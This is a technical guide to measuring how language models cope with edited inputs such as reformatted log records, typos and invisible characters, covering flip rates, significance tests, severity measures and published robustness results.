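Numbers are especially difficult for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of these models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models scored the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and when the figures were four-digit whole numbers they did no better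 than chance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values. According to *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), when GPT-4o and other chat models are asked how similar two numbers are, their answers also reflect both the values and how they are written.

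In machine data, even a good sense of quantity isn't enough. The web status codes 401 and 404 are close in value, but one means that the user isn't authorised and the other that the page doesn't exist. None of these studies tested judges on addresses or status codes, so they don't give an error rate for logs. A tester can avoid the problem by using exact checks wherever they exist:

| Original | Edited | Characters changed | Same fact? | Exact check |
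|---|---|---|---|---|
| `192.0.2.7` | `192.0.2.8` | 1 | No, another address | Compare the addresses |
| `status=200` | `status=500` | 1 | No, success becomes a server error | Compare the codes |
| `2003-10-11T22:14:15Z` | `2003-10-12T00:14:15+02:00` | 9 | Yes | Convert both to the same time zone |
| `2001:db8::7` | `2001:db8:0:0:0:0:0:7` | 9 | Yes | Expand both addresses |

A judge can also overestimate how much has changed. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) compares GPT-5's descriptions of edits to security rules with a parser's record of the same edits. When someone added a filename to a list in an existing condition, GPT-5 tended to report a new condition, while the parser recorded a changed value.

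For free text, a judge model can still be useful if it answers the test question from the edited record instead of rating similarity. The tester should first check how many edits it catches from a set known to change the answer. The judge should also be a different model from the one under test, because otherwise both could misread the same record. People should review a sample of the rejected edits, because if the judge rejects valid edits that it misreads, the remaining tests will be easier than real drift.

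### Severity

A rate of 5% means different things for different types of edit. If each character has an independent 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, so about 23% of such words change. In general, if an edit changes each unit with probability *p*, the chance that a text of *n* units changes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The failed-login message has 58 characters and nine words. At the same nominal rate of 5%, the share of such messages with at least one change varies greatly:

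| What has a 5% chance of changing | Messages with at least one change |
|---|---|
| Each character | 95% |
| Each word | 37% |
| Each record | 5% |

A model that does worse with 5% of characters changed than with 5% of words changed may have received more damaged text, because changing about 1% of characters is enough to change about 5% of five-letter words. Protected spans also lower the share of the whole message that changes. Protecting the outcome, account, address and port in this message leaves 31 characters open to edits, so changing 5% of those alters only 2.7% of the message.

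It is therefore better to measure severity after the edit. Golsefid defines the size of the change as 1 − 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters in the original and edited texts and *T* is their combined length. If an edit was meant to reach level 3 but only reaches level 2, Golsefid records it as level 2. However, each type of edit has its own boundaries between levels, so level 3 can be a different amount of change for typos than for paraphrases.

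Measures like this don't show how important a change is. In the failed-login message, doubling two spaces and changing the last digit of the address both have a severity of 1.7%. It is useful to save the shares of characters, tokens and records changed. The token share depends on the model's tokenizer, so the same edit can have a different severity for each model. With these figures, a tester can compare different types of edit at a similar measured severity, or follow one type as its severity increases.

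### Controls

The test needs an unedited copy of each record that goes through the same software as the edited one. For a format conversion, this means parsing each record and writing it out again in its original format. If the model's answers change after conversion, the cause may be that the software lost a line ending or changed the text encoding, rather than the new format. Aksoy and colleagues found a fault this way when they had a model extract facts from two documents and scored the overlap. Identical documents averaged 58 out of 100 because the model extracted different facts each time.

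Repeated runs on the clean records show how much the answers vary without any edit. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran each input three times at temperature 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness. They tested document services based on four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. In the worst case, only 11% of items received the same decision in all three runs. Golsefid repeated the clean problems three times but ran the edited ones once. Repeating both is better, because a new format may make the answers less stable without changing the most common answer. Romanou and colleagues ran everything once, so they treat their estimate of the variation caused by edits as an upper limit.

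A third control is a label-changing edit (see the first section) of the same size as the label-preserving one. In the example, replacing `Failed` with `Rejected` leaves the right answer at "no", while replacing it with `Accepted` changes it to "yes". Both edits replace a six-letter word with an eight-letter one and take six single-character changes, so edit size can't explain a difference between the model's answers.

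The new value has to be consistent throughout the input. If another line still records a failed authentication, the edited log is contradictory and has no clear right answer. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a procedure for question answering in which a language model picks one value that determines the answer and rewrites every passage that states or implies it. Of 64 edits that changed a number, 56 passed validation.

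Finally, some types of edit should stay out of any tuning. If engineers adjust a prompt until the model handles doubled spaces and tabs, a good score on those edits doesn't show that it can handle renamed fields. The tester should hold back whole types of edit, because a random split of the records would put the same types on both sides. The tester should also hold back some templates and keep all versions of a record on the same side of the split. Once the engineers use a held-back result to choose between two prompts, that type of edit has become part of the tuning, and the next test needs a new one.

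## Scoring a model on the suite

After running the model, a tester has the correct answer for each record, the model's answer to the clean version and its answer to the edited one. Suppose an edit changes the layout of 200 login records, and the model is right on 180 of them before the edit and 178 after. Twelve right answers became wrong (breaks) and ten wrong answers became right (repairs):

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
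|---|---|---|
| Right before | 168 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

The performance drop, the clean score minus the edited score, is 90% − 89% = 1 percentage point. The flip rate, the share of records whose answer changes between right and wrong, is (12 + 10) / 200 = 11%. The drop is much smaller because the ten repairs cancel out ten of the 12 breaks. The flip rate matters more to an analyst who acts on individual answers.

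Agreement with the clean answer is the share of records on which the model gives the same answer to the clean and perturbed inputs, right or wrong. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100% minus the flip rate, here 89%. If the question asks for an account name, the model can also replace one wrong name with another. If it does so on four of the ten records it gets wrong both times, agreement falls to 87% while the flip rate stays at 11%. An engineer can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers, so it can be used on unlabelled live records.

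The term "flips" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares language models with compressed versions of themselves. Compression usually changed accuracy by 2% or less, but could change 5% or more of the answers. Compressed models with many flips also did worse in a test of conversation, even where accuracy had barely changed.

When a suite includes several edits, the worst-case drop is the clean score minus the lowest edited score, and the range is the highest score minus the lowest. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues added characters to both ends of exam questions. Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) scored 78.6% on clean questions, 76.8% with added quotation marks and 80.1% with added spaces, which gives a worst-case drop of 1.8 points and a range of 3.3.

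The worst-case drop tends to grow with the number of edits tested, even if all of them are harmless. In the login example, each measured drop has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If ten harmless edits had independent errors of that size, the largest drop would average about 3.6 points. A tester should therefore repeat the worst edit on new records before reporting its effect.

Some studies divide the drop by the clean score, and testers can do the same with the F1 scores of log detectors. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that this treats gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a gain of 700%, and the ratio is undefined if the clean score is zero. They suggest Cohen's *h*, which for a clean score *p* and an edited score *q* is

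*h* = 2 arcsin √*q* − 2 arcsin √*p*.

It gives −1.57 for the fall and +1.57 for the rise. Percentage points are also symmetric and are easier to explain, so they are a sensible default.

### Testing whether a drop is due to chance

Both scores in the example come from the same records, so the test should compare them record by record. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the records that flipped. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to be a break or a repair, like the toss of a coin. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact one-sided version. With *b* breaks and *c* repairs, it gives the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses:

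*p* = Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed from *k* = *b* to *b* + *c*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For 12 breaks and 10 repairs, *p* is 0.42, so the 1-point drop could easily be chance. If the same 22 flips were 18 breaks and 4 repairs, the flip rate would still be 11%, but the drop would be 7 points and *p* would be 0.002.

A high *p* doesn't show that the edit is harmless. The standard error of the drop over *N* records is

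√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*) / *N*,

which gives 2.3 points here and a 95% confidence interval from −3.6 to 5.6 points. A real drop of 5 points is therefore consistent with the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 1-point drop at this flip rate, with the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 6,800 records.

Without the pairing, the standard error would be 3.1 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains the difference by separating error due to the limited choice of questions from error due to randomness in the model's answers. Comparing answers to the same question can remove much of the first kind.

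McNemar's test can't detect damage that is offset by repairs. An edit that broke 100 answers and repaired 100 others would give a *p* of about 0.5, however many records there were. The test also can't show what caused any single flip, which may have nothing to do with the edit.

### Flips without any edit

Kübler and colleagues used the test to compare versions of a model, not formats, but their controls apply here too. They ran Llama 3.1 8B (2024) twice on 25,282 questions with the same settings and random word choice turned off, and 1.3% of the answers still flipped. Changing only the hardware or the software that ran the model produced flip rates of up to 2.8%. They attribute the flips to rounding errors, which can add up differently from run to run. In the login example, an 11% flip rate would therefore be strong evidence of format sensitivity if 1% of the answers flipped in the clean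 reruns, but not if 10% did.

*MAWILE* measures both rates for models that grade other models' answers. When GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) compared pairs of answers to search questions, it changed its verdict in about 5% of unedited reruns and 10.5% of cases with harmless edits. Although the small Gemma 3 4B (2025) changed its verdict in under 0.5% of reruns, it did so in 14% to 16% of the edited cases.

Even two good free-text answers rarely match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, propose drawing several answers to the clean input and several to the edited one. They compare the similarity among the clean-input answers with the similarity between the two sets, then use a permutation test to check whether the difference exceeds chance. Their similarity measure uses embeddings, which can miss a changed number, as the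 previous section explained. For logs, it is safer to extract the account, address and outcome from each answer and compare those.

### Brittlebench's split between hard questions and sensitive ones

A model that scores 75% across many versions of a test may always fail the same quarter of the questions, or it may fail different ones depending on the format. Romanou and colleagues separate these cases by splitting the variance of the results. Let *Yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly in variant *j*, and 0 if not. Let *pᵢ* be the share of variants in which item *i* is right, and *p̄* the average of *pᵢ* over all items. Because every result is 0 or 1, the total variance is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). It splits into

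*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The first term is the variance between items (item difficulty), and the second is the variance within items (prompt sensitivity). The equation holds because the first term equals the mean of *pᵢ*² minus *p̄*², the second equals *p̄* minus the mean of *pᵢ*², and their sum is *p̄* − *p̄*².

If a model answers one item correctly in all four of its variants and a second item correctly in two of four, then *p*₁ = 1, *p*₂ = 0.5 and *p̄* = 0.75.

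| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty, (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Prompt sensitivity, *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sum | | | 0.1875 |

The brittleness score is the share of the variance due to prompt sensitivity, here 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

This share can rise when a model improves. If the model got the second item right in three variants instead of two, prompt sensitivity would fall to 0.094, but item difficulty would fall faster, to 0.016, so the brittleness score would be 86%. Conversely, a model that always got the first item right and always failed the second would score 0%. A report should therefore include prompt sensitivity and accuracy alongside the score. Romanou and colleagues also note that a harsher set of edits raises the score, so it can only be used to compare models tested on the same suite.

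The full equation has a third term, for variation between runs of the same variant. Brittlebench runs each variant only once, so it counts this variation as prompt sensitivity. In the example, a model that always answered the first question correctly but guessed the second at random could also get the second right in two of its four variants. If each variant were repeated, a format-sensitive model would be right every time in two variants and wrong every time in the other two, while a guessing model would have mixed results in all four.

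### What Brittlebench found

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench covers six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, plus one test of programming and one of school mathematics. The edits fall into four groups: changes to words and the spaces between them, padding at both ends of the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. The table shows the worst-case drop in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice tests, in percentage points. GPT-5 (2025) ran with minimal reasoning, and the open-weight models date from 2024 and 2025.

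| Model | Clean score | Words and spaces | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Romanou and colleagues report drops of up to about 21%, the largest being for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. Of the edits in the first group, extra runs of spaces were the worst for Claude Opus 4.5, and typos were the worst for GPT-5. The typo program had a 50% chance of selecting each word, so these questions contained far more errors than a typical software update would introduce. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the results don't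 establish that Claude is more robust.

Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where two models with nearly equal scores simply swapped places. Only repeated runs would show how often the ranking would have changed without the edit.

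A tester can't assume that more reasoning makes a model less sensitive to format. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in 10% of words. GPT-5.4's (2026) average accuracy over four tests fell by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and by 14.7 points with high reasoning. In Brittlebench, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The two studies used different edits and questions.

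### When the scoring causes the drop

A model can give the right answer and still get no credit because the scoring program can't parse it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which a misleading hint seemed to lower accuracy by 38.5 points, from 154 correct responses out of 400 to none. Every response marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the scoring program treated as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 responses were scored as correct.

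In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from two common scoring methods. Rigid answer matching looks for the answer in a fixed form. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that the model gives to options such as A, B, C and D, without using a written answer. A model about to write "The answer is B" may give all four letters a low probability at the start, and a small change in the prompt can then alter which letter has the highest probability.

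Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with 12 differently worded prompts. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so careful scoring rules can also prevent this variation.

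But some sensitivity remained when people marked the answers. Hua and colleagues took 50 questions from each of six tests and collected one model's answers under all 12 prompts. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict every time, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% did. Average accuracy can stay almost constant when verdicts change, because a new prompt makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Some of the differences may be random, since the model answered each question only once per prompt. The study varied the instructions and answer format but not the facts or data in the questions, so it doesn't show that models tolerate changes in the records they read.

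Likelihood scoring can't explain the Brittlebench results, because the models wrote out their answers and a program read the letter from a marked field. A missing or malformed field could still lower the score. On the programming test, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% after word-level edits, partly because the model copied the split words into its code. The intended logic was often intact, but the code didn't run. Code that doesn't run is a real failure if another program has to run it, even if it is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

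A report should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), one model gave a readable answer for only 175 of 717 claims that an edit had made false. Its accuracy was 74% on those 175, but 18% on all 717 when unreadable answers counted as wrong. Leaving out unreadable answers inflates a model's score when it fails to answer difficult questions.

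Model judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions changed the preferred answer on two of ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini. Those judges chose the better of two responses, which is harder than checking an answer against a known one. In *MAWILE*, GPT-5.6 Luna changed only 0.7% of its verdicts on mathematics answers after harmless edits.

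For log records, the simplest solution is to ask the model for a fixed set of fields and convert equivalent values to a common form before comparing them. A person should then read some of the responses marked wrong, for both clean and edited records. If the responses to edited records more often contain the right answer in an unexpected form, the edit has affected the output format and not the model's understanding of the record.

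### Reporting by edit type and severity

An average over the whole suite depends on how many edits of each kind it contains. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) applied four edits to chatbot-style requests. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered scores the most, swapping neighbouring words lowered them by 2.2 points on average, and removing capital letters had no measurable effect. Adding ten more edits as harmless as removing capitals would improve the average without any change in the models. Accuracy on clean text also didn't predict how well a model handled typos. Qwen2 7B had the highest clean accuracy, but typos lowered its score by nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5 7B's.

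Each edit type needs its own row, with the drop, the flip rate, the rerun flip rate and the number of records and templates. Where severity can vary, results at a single level can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics. The models' average accuracy was 62% with keyboard typos in 5% of words, but 19% with typos in 30%.

Golsefid summarises such curves with a "Collapse Point", the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's clean score. For a model with a clean score of 90%, that means accuracy below 72%. The study's models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025). They collapsed at different levels for different types of edit, so one overall figure would have hidden their weak points.

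A larger edit doesn't always do more damage. *AgentPerturb* (2026) changed the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High, a model working as an agent. Replacing a tool's description was the smallest edit but caused the largest drop in success, while removing a tool lowered success by only about five points. A tester should therefore measure the effect at each severity rather than infer it from the size of the edit.

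Measuring accuracy alone can also miss a drop in how reliable a model's confidence is. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text, and even the stronger edits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. But all six models' probabilities for their answers became less reliable. If a system sends only low-confidence cases to an analyst, it may then send the wrong ones even though accuracy looks stable.

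Label-changing edits need a separate score, the share on which the model switches to the new correct answer. In *MAWILE*, Gemma 3 4B changed under 4% of its verdicts on mathematics answers after harmless edits, but it also detected only about 10% of the edits that made an answer worse. Much of its apparent robustness may have been a failure to detect changes.

### Uncertainty when one change affects every record

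McNemar's test treats each record as a separate piece of evidence, but records that share a reworded template are not independent. If each template supplies *m* of the *n* records, and the changes in score within a template have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of records is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If the 200 login records came from 20 templates with ten records each, and *ρ* were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 36 independent records. The standard error of the drop would rise from 2.3 to 5.5 points.

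One remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole templates at random, with replacement, and recalculates the drop each time. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval. Romanou and colleagues resampled whole benchmarks in the same way, which is why their intervals are so wide.

To estimate how the model would handle timestamp changes in general, the tester needs to test several timestamp styles and should treat each style as one observation. Resampling records cannot make up for testing only one version of a change.

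Testing many edits also produces false alarms. If 20 harmless edits each have an independent 5% chance of being flagged as harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be. A simple correction is to divide the significance level by the number of edits, which gives 0.25% for each of the 20. Kübler and colleagues also describe ways to combine tests. Pooling all the flips is best for detecting damage spread across many tasks, while using only the largest standardised drop is best when one task is affected. Their methods assume that each task has its own questions, but a perturbation suite usually applies every edit to the same records. Dividing the significance level remains valid in that case.

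### Setting a pass threshold

Fixed limits such as "a drop of no more than 2 points" don't account for uncertainty or for how serious the errors are. Kübler and colleagues found a statistically clear drop of 0.79 points in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its intermediate results less precisely. That version would have passed a 2-point limit, but whether a 0.79-point drop matters depends on which answers went wrong.

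Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 logins a day, of which 10 are attacks. A missed attack costs $5,000 on average, and a false alarm costs $10 of an analyst's time. The extra daily cost of an edit is

attacks × rise in miss rate × $5,000 + normal logins × rise in false-alarm rate × $10.

| | Rise in error rate | Drop in overall accuracy | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A: more missed attacks | 2 points | 0.002 points | $1,000 |
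| Edit B: more false alarms | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | $500 |

Edit A costs twice as much, although its effect on overall accuracy is 250 times smaller. If the company can accept an extra $250 a day until someone fixes the problem, it can tolerate a rise of at most 0.5 points in the miss rate, provided false alarms don't also increase.

When errors have no obvious numerical penalty, a tester can grade them by how serious their consequences are. *ParseBench-2* (2026) does this for programs that convert documents to text. A critical error, such as a wrong value in a form, must lower the score by at least ten points, while a harmless layout difference must not lower it. These grades rest on expert judgement, so the people who will use the output should help set them.

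The model passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the added errors is below the limit. Finding no significant increase in errors isn't enough, because a very small test would almost never detect one. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, even a test with no breaks would need about 600 independent attack records to meet the 0.5-point limit on missed attacks.

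## Character substitutions and other changes inside words

The smallest edits in a perturbation suite change single characters. Most published tests of this kind imitate typing errors, but a new software version or text encoding is more likely to change capital letters, quotation marks, accented letters or invisible characters.

| Edit | Example | Would a change of software or encoding produce it? | Could a program restore the original? |
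|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | `Failed` becomes `FAILED` | Yes, if a new tool writes outcomes in capitals | Not if case distinguishes two names |
| Look-alike characters | `'su root'` becomes `‘su root’` | Yes for quotation marks and dashes, rarely for letters | Usually, with a list of look-alikes |
| Misread encoding | `José` becomes `JosÃ©` | Yes | Usually |
| Missing character | `José` becomes `Jos?` | Yes, if the new encoding has no `é` | No |
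| Invisible characters | A null character follows every letter | Yes | Usually |
| Adjacent-key typo | `Failed` becomes `Fsiled` | Only if a developer mistypes a template | Often for words, rarely for values |
| Swapped letters | `Failed` becomes `Fialed` | Only if a developer mistypes a template | Often for words, rarely for values |

An encoding is a rule for storing characters as bytes. UTF-8, the most common one, stores `é` as two bytes, which a program expecting the older Latin-1 encoding reads as `Ã©`. English letters have the same bytes in both encodings, so a test set with only English names can't reveal this fault. UTF-16, which some Windows tools use, stores an English letter as two bytes, one of which is zero, so a program that reads the file one byte at a time finds a null character next to every letter. Logging tools can also write colour codes meant for a screen into a file.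 Each code starts with an invisible character, followed by visible text such as `[31m`.

Changing the case of ordinary words is usually harmless. In the test of chatbot-style requests from the previous section, removing capitals had no measurable effect. But Linux treats account names and file paths that differ only in case as different. Look-alike letters can also change what a text refers to. For example, a web address with a Cyrillic `о` in place of a Latin one leads to a different site. Such letters are more typical of attackers than of software updates.

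### Lost information and unfamiliar tokens

A character edit can remove information that the model needs, or it can leave the information in place but split it into unfamiliar tokens. An edit *t* loses no information if two different records never become the same record:

*t*(*x*₁) ≠ *t*(*x*₂) whenever *x*₁ ≠ *x*₂.

Changing the fixed word `Failed` to `FAILED` changes the tokens but loses no information. Changing port `50122` to `50123` loses the original port number, though the new tokens are as ordinary as the old ones. A typo in a word often loses information and also produces unusual tokens.

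Researchers can separate the effects of changed characters from those of changed tokens by bypassing the tokenizer. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, `cat` could be one token or the two tokens `c` and `at`. Passing an unusual split directly to the model changes the tokens but not the characters. Software updates never do this, so these tests serve only to isolate one cause of errors.

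In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three small models from 2024 with 20 benchmarks. They split the text either into single characters or in a way chosen at random from all splits finer than the usual one. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
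| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally did more harm. The models seem to recognise oddly split words but treat them as misspellings. Llama 3.1 8B repeated such words correctly 92% of the time. When asked to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the other was spelt correctly but oddly split, it was right 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

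Splits can matter much more for numbers. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so `1000000` becomes `100`, `000` and `0`. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Tolerance of odd splits develops gradually during training. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B's internal state after it read a programming task with the usual tokens and after it read the same task with about half of them split differently. As training progressed, the difference shrank in most of the layers they examined but never disappeared, and in the final layer it grew. On 164 Python tasks, unusual splits made the model fail more often on average, but they also led to correct programs for some tasks that the model never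 solved in repeated attempts with the usual split.

### Invisible characters, typos and shuffled letters

In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (2025, latest version February 2026), Zhuo, Ning and colleagues compared three much harsher edits on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first inserts a random invisible character after every character, including digits and spaces. The second adds typos, making a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion in each selected word. The third shuffles all the letters of a word. The last two edits apply only to words made entirely of letters, so they leave numerals intact.

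The table shows accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B (both 2025) and Llama 3.1 70B (2024). DeepSeek-Reasoner is the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that reasons before it answers.

| Model | Clean | One invisible character after each | Typos in 30% of words | Typos in all words | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 38.4% |
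| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 94.1% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 1.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 35.8% |

Shuffling the letters in a word and adding typos both produce unfamiliar tokens, but shuffling keeps every letter. All the models did better with shuffled letters in every word than with typos in every word, which suggests that missing and wrong letters do more harm than unfamiliar tokens. The ranking of the models also depends on the type of edit. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better than Qwen3 30B with typos in 30% of words, but far worse with invisible characters.

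Invisible characters remove no information from a problem, but inserting them lowered Qwen3 30B's score by 51 points without reasoning. Splitting words accounts for less than 3 of those points, because the model still scored 91.4% without reasoning when Zhuo and colleagues gave it the clean problems one character at a time. The rest of the loss seems to come from the extra tokens between the letters.

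Accuracy also depends on the variety of the inserted characters. In a separate test of Qwen3 30B, accuracy was 67.1% when the same invisible character appeared throughout and 2.2% when the program drew from all 256 in the set. An encoding fault usually inserts the same character every time, so the 67.1% result is probably closer to the effect of real drift, although the study did not test null characters.

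Inserting a visible letter can lower accuracy more than inserting an invisible character. With an `A` after every character, accuracy fell to 3.2%, because the tokenizer often merged the `A` with a neighbouring letter into one token. When the researchers made every character a separate token, this unusually large drop disappeared.

### How models recover the original text

A model can remove noise by writing out a clean version of the question before solving it. Qwen3 30B without reasoning did this in 67.3% of its responses to problems with one invisible character after each visible one. It got 49.6% of those right, compared with 33% of the others. The correlation alone doesn't show that rewriting helped, because some problems may have been easier both to rewrite and to solve.

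Zhuo and colleagues then told the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and asked it to remove them. Accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% without reasoning and from 57.5% to 72.8% with it. Adding one worked example raised accuracy without reasoning to 78.8%. Because these prompts also identified the noise, some of the gain may have come from that information rather than from rewriting the text.

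A test with shuffled letters separates the two better. When 30% of words had their letters shuffled, the model scored 76.0% if told to rewrite the question and 68.8% if told not to. When every word had its letters shuffled, the scores were 34.5% and 35.0%, and many of the rewritten questions contained errors.

There is also evidence that models recover a word internally before writing anything, which is called implicit denoising. After reading `t`, `h` and `e` with invisible characters between them, Qwen3 30B wrote `the` as a single token instead of copying the letters one by one. In the smaller Qwen3 14B, some of the components that select which tokens to use concentrated on the visible characters. But Zhuo and colleagues did not establish how the process works.

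Invisible characters can also do more harm in longer texts. Adding a long, irrelevant passage before each problem and invisible characters throughout reduced Qwen3 30B's accuracy without reasoning from 43.4% to 5.2%. The passage alone reduced it by only about one point. A fault that a model tolerates in a single log record could therefore cause errors in a file of several hundred, so tests should use inputs as long as those in the working system.

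### Single-letter typos

The typos in these tests and in Brittlebench are much denser than the occasional misspelling in a log template. Zhu and colleagues altered 5% to 30% of words, making only one error in each, either an adjacent-key typo or a swap of two adjacent characters. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without changing its words.

With 10% of words affected, the accuracy of Qwen3.5 9B (2026) on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with adjacent-key typos and to 56.9% with swaps. Accuracy was 84.0% with fillers, so the longer input was not the main cause of the drop. Across the study's four small open-weight models, average accuracy fell from 55% with swaps in 5% of words to 11% with swaps in 30%.

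Zhu and colleagues propose that typos break words into unusual tokens, which then draw attention away from the rest of the problem. Attention is how a model weighs the other tokens in a text as it processes each one. When 30% of words contained swaps, the damaged tokens received 17% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% in Qwen3.5 9B.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models the attention pattern from the clean text but left the damaged tokens in place. Accuracy fell further in three of the four models. Restoring both the attention pattern and the original tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 problems per model. The models apparently need to attend to the damaged tokens to work out the original word.

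The evidence that unusual tokens are the main cause is weaker. On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues found that random token splits throughout a problem lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 11.7 points, while in the attention study, character swaps in 10% of words lowered the same model's score by 27.8 points. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changes to the letters and digits themselves cause much of the drop.

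Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B (2024) on 100 GSM8K problems with the character confusions typical of scanned text. These errors split more words into pieces than character swaps did, but accuracy was 91%, compared with 79% for swaps and 95% for clean text. The researchers suggest this is because the resulting pieces also appeared in the models' training data.

The effect of a typo also depends on its location. In problems with an added irrelevant sentence, swaps in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. Similarly, a damaged word in a log header may have little effect if the question is about the message.

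### Realistic typos

Some letter errors are more common than others, and models may have seen the common ones in training. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, and it does not change numbers or number words. People judged its English sentences natural about twice as often as sentences with unconstrained errors.

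The study covered 18 open-weight models of up to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families (2024 and 2025). With typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests, lost on average 3.7% to 9.9% of the scores they achieved without typos. Scores fell more in mathematics than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The losses also varied by language. Gemma's average score fell by 11.9% in Russian but not at all in English.

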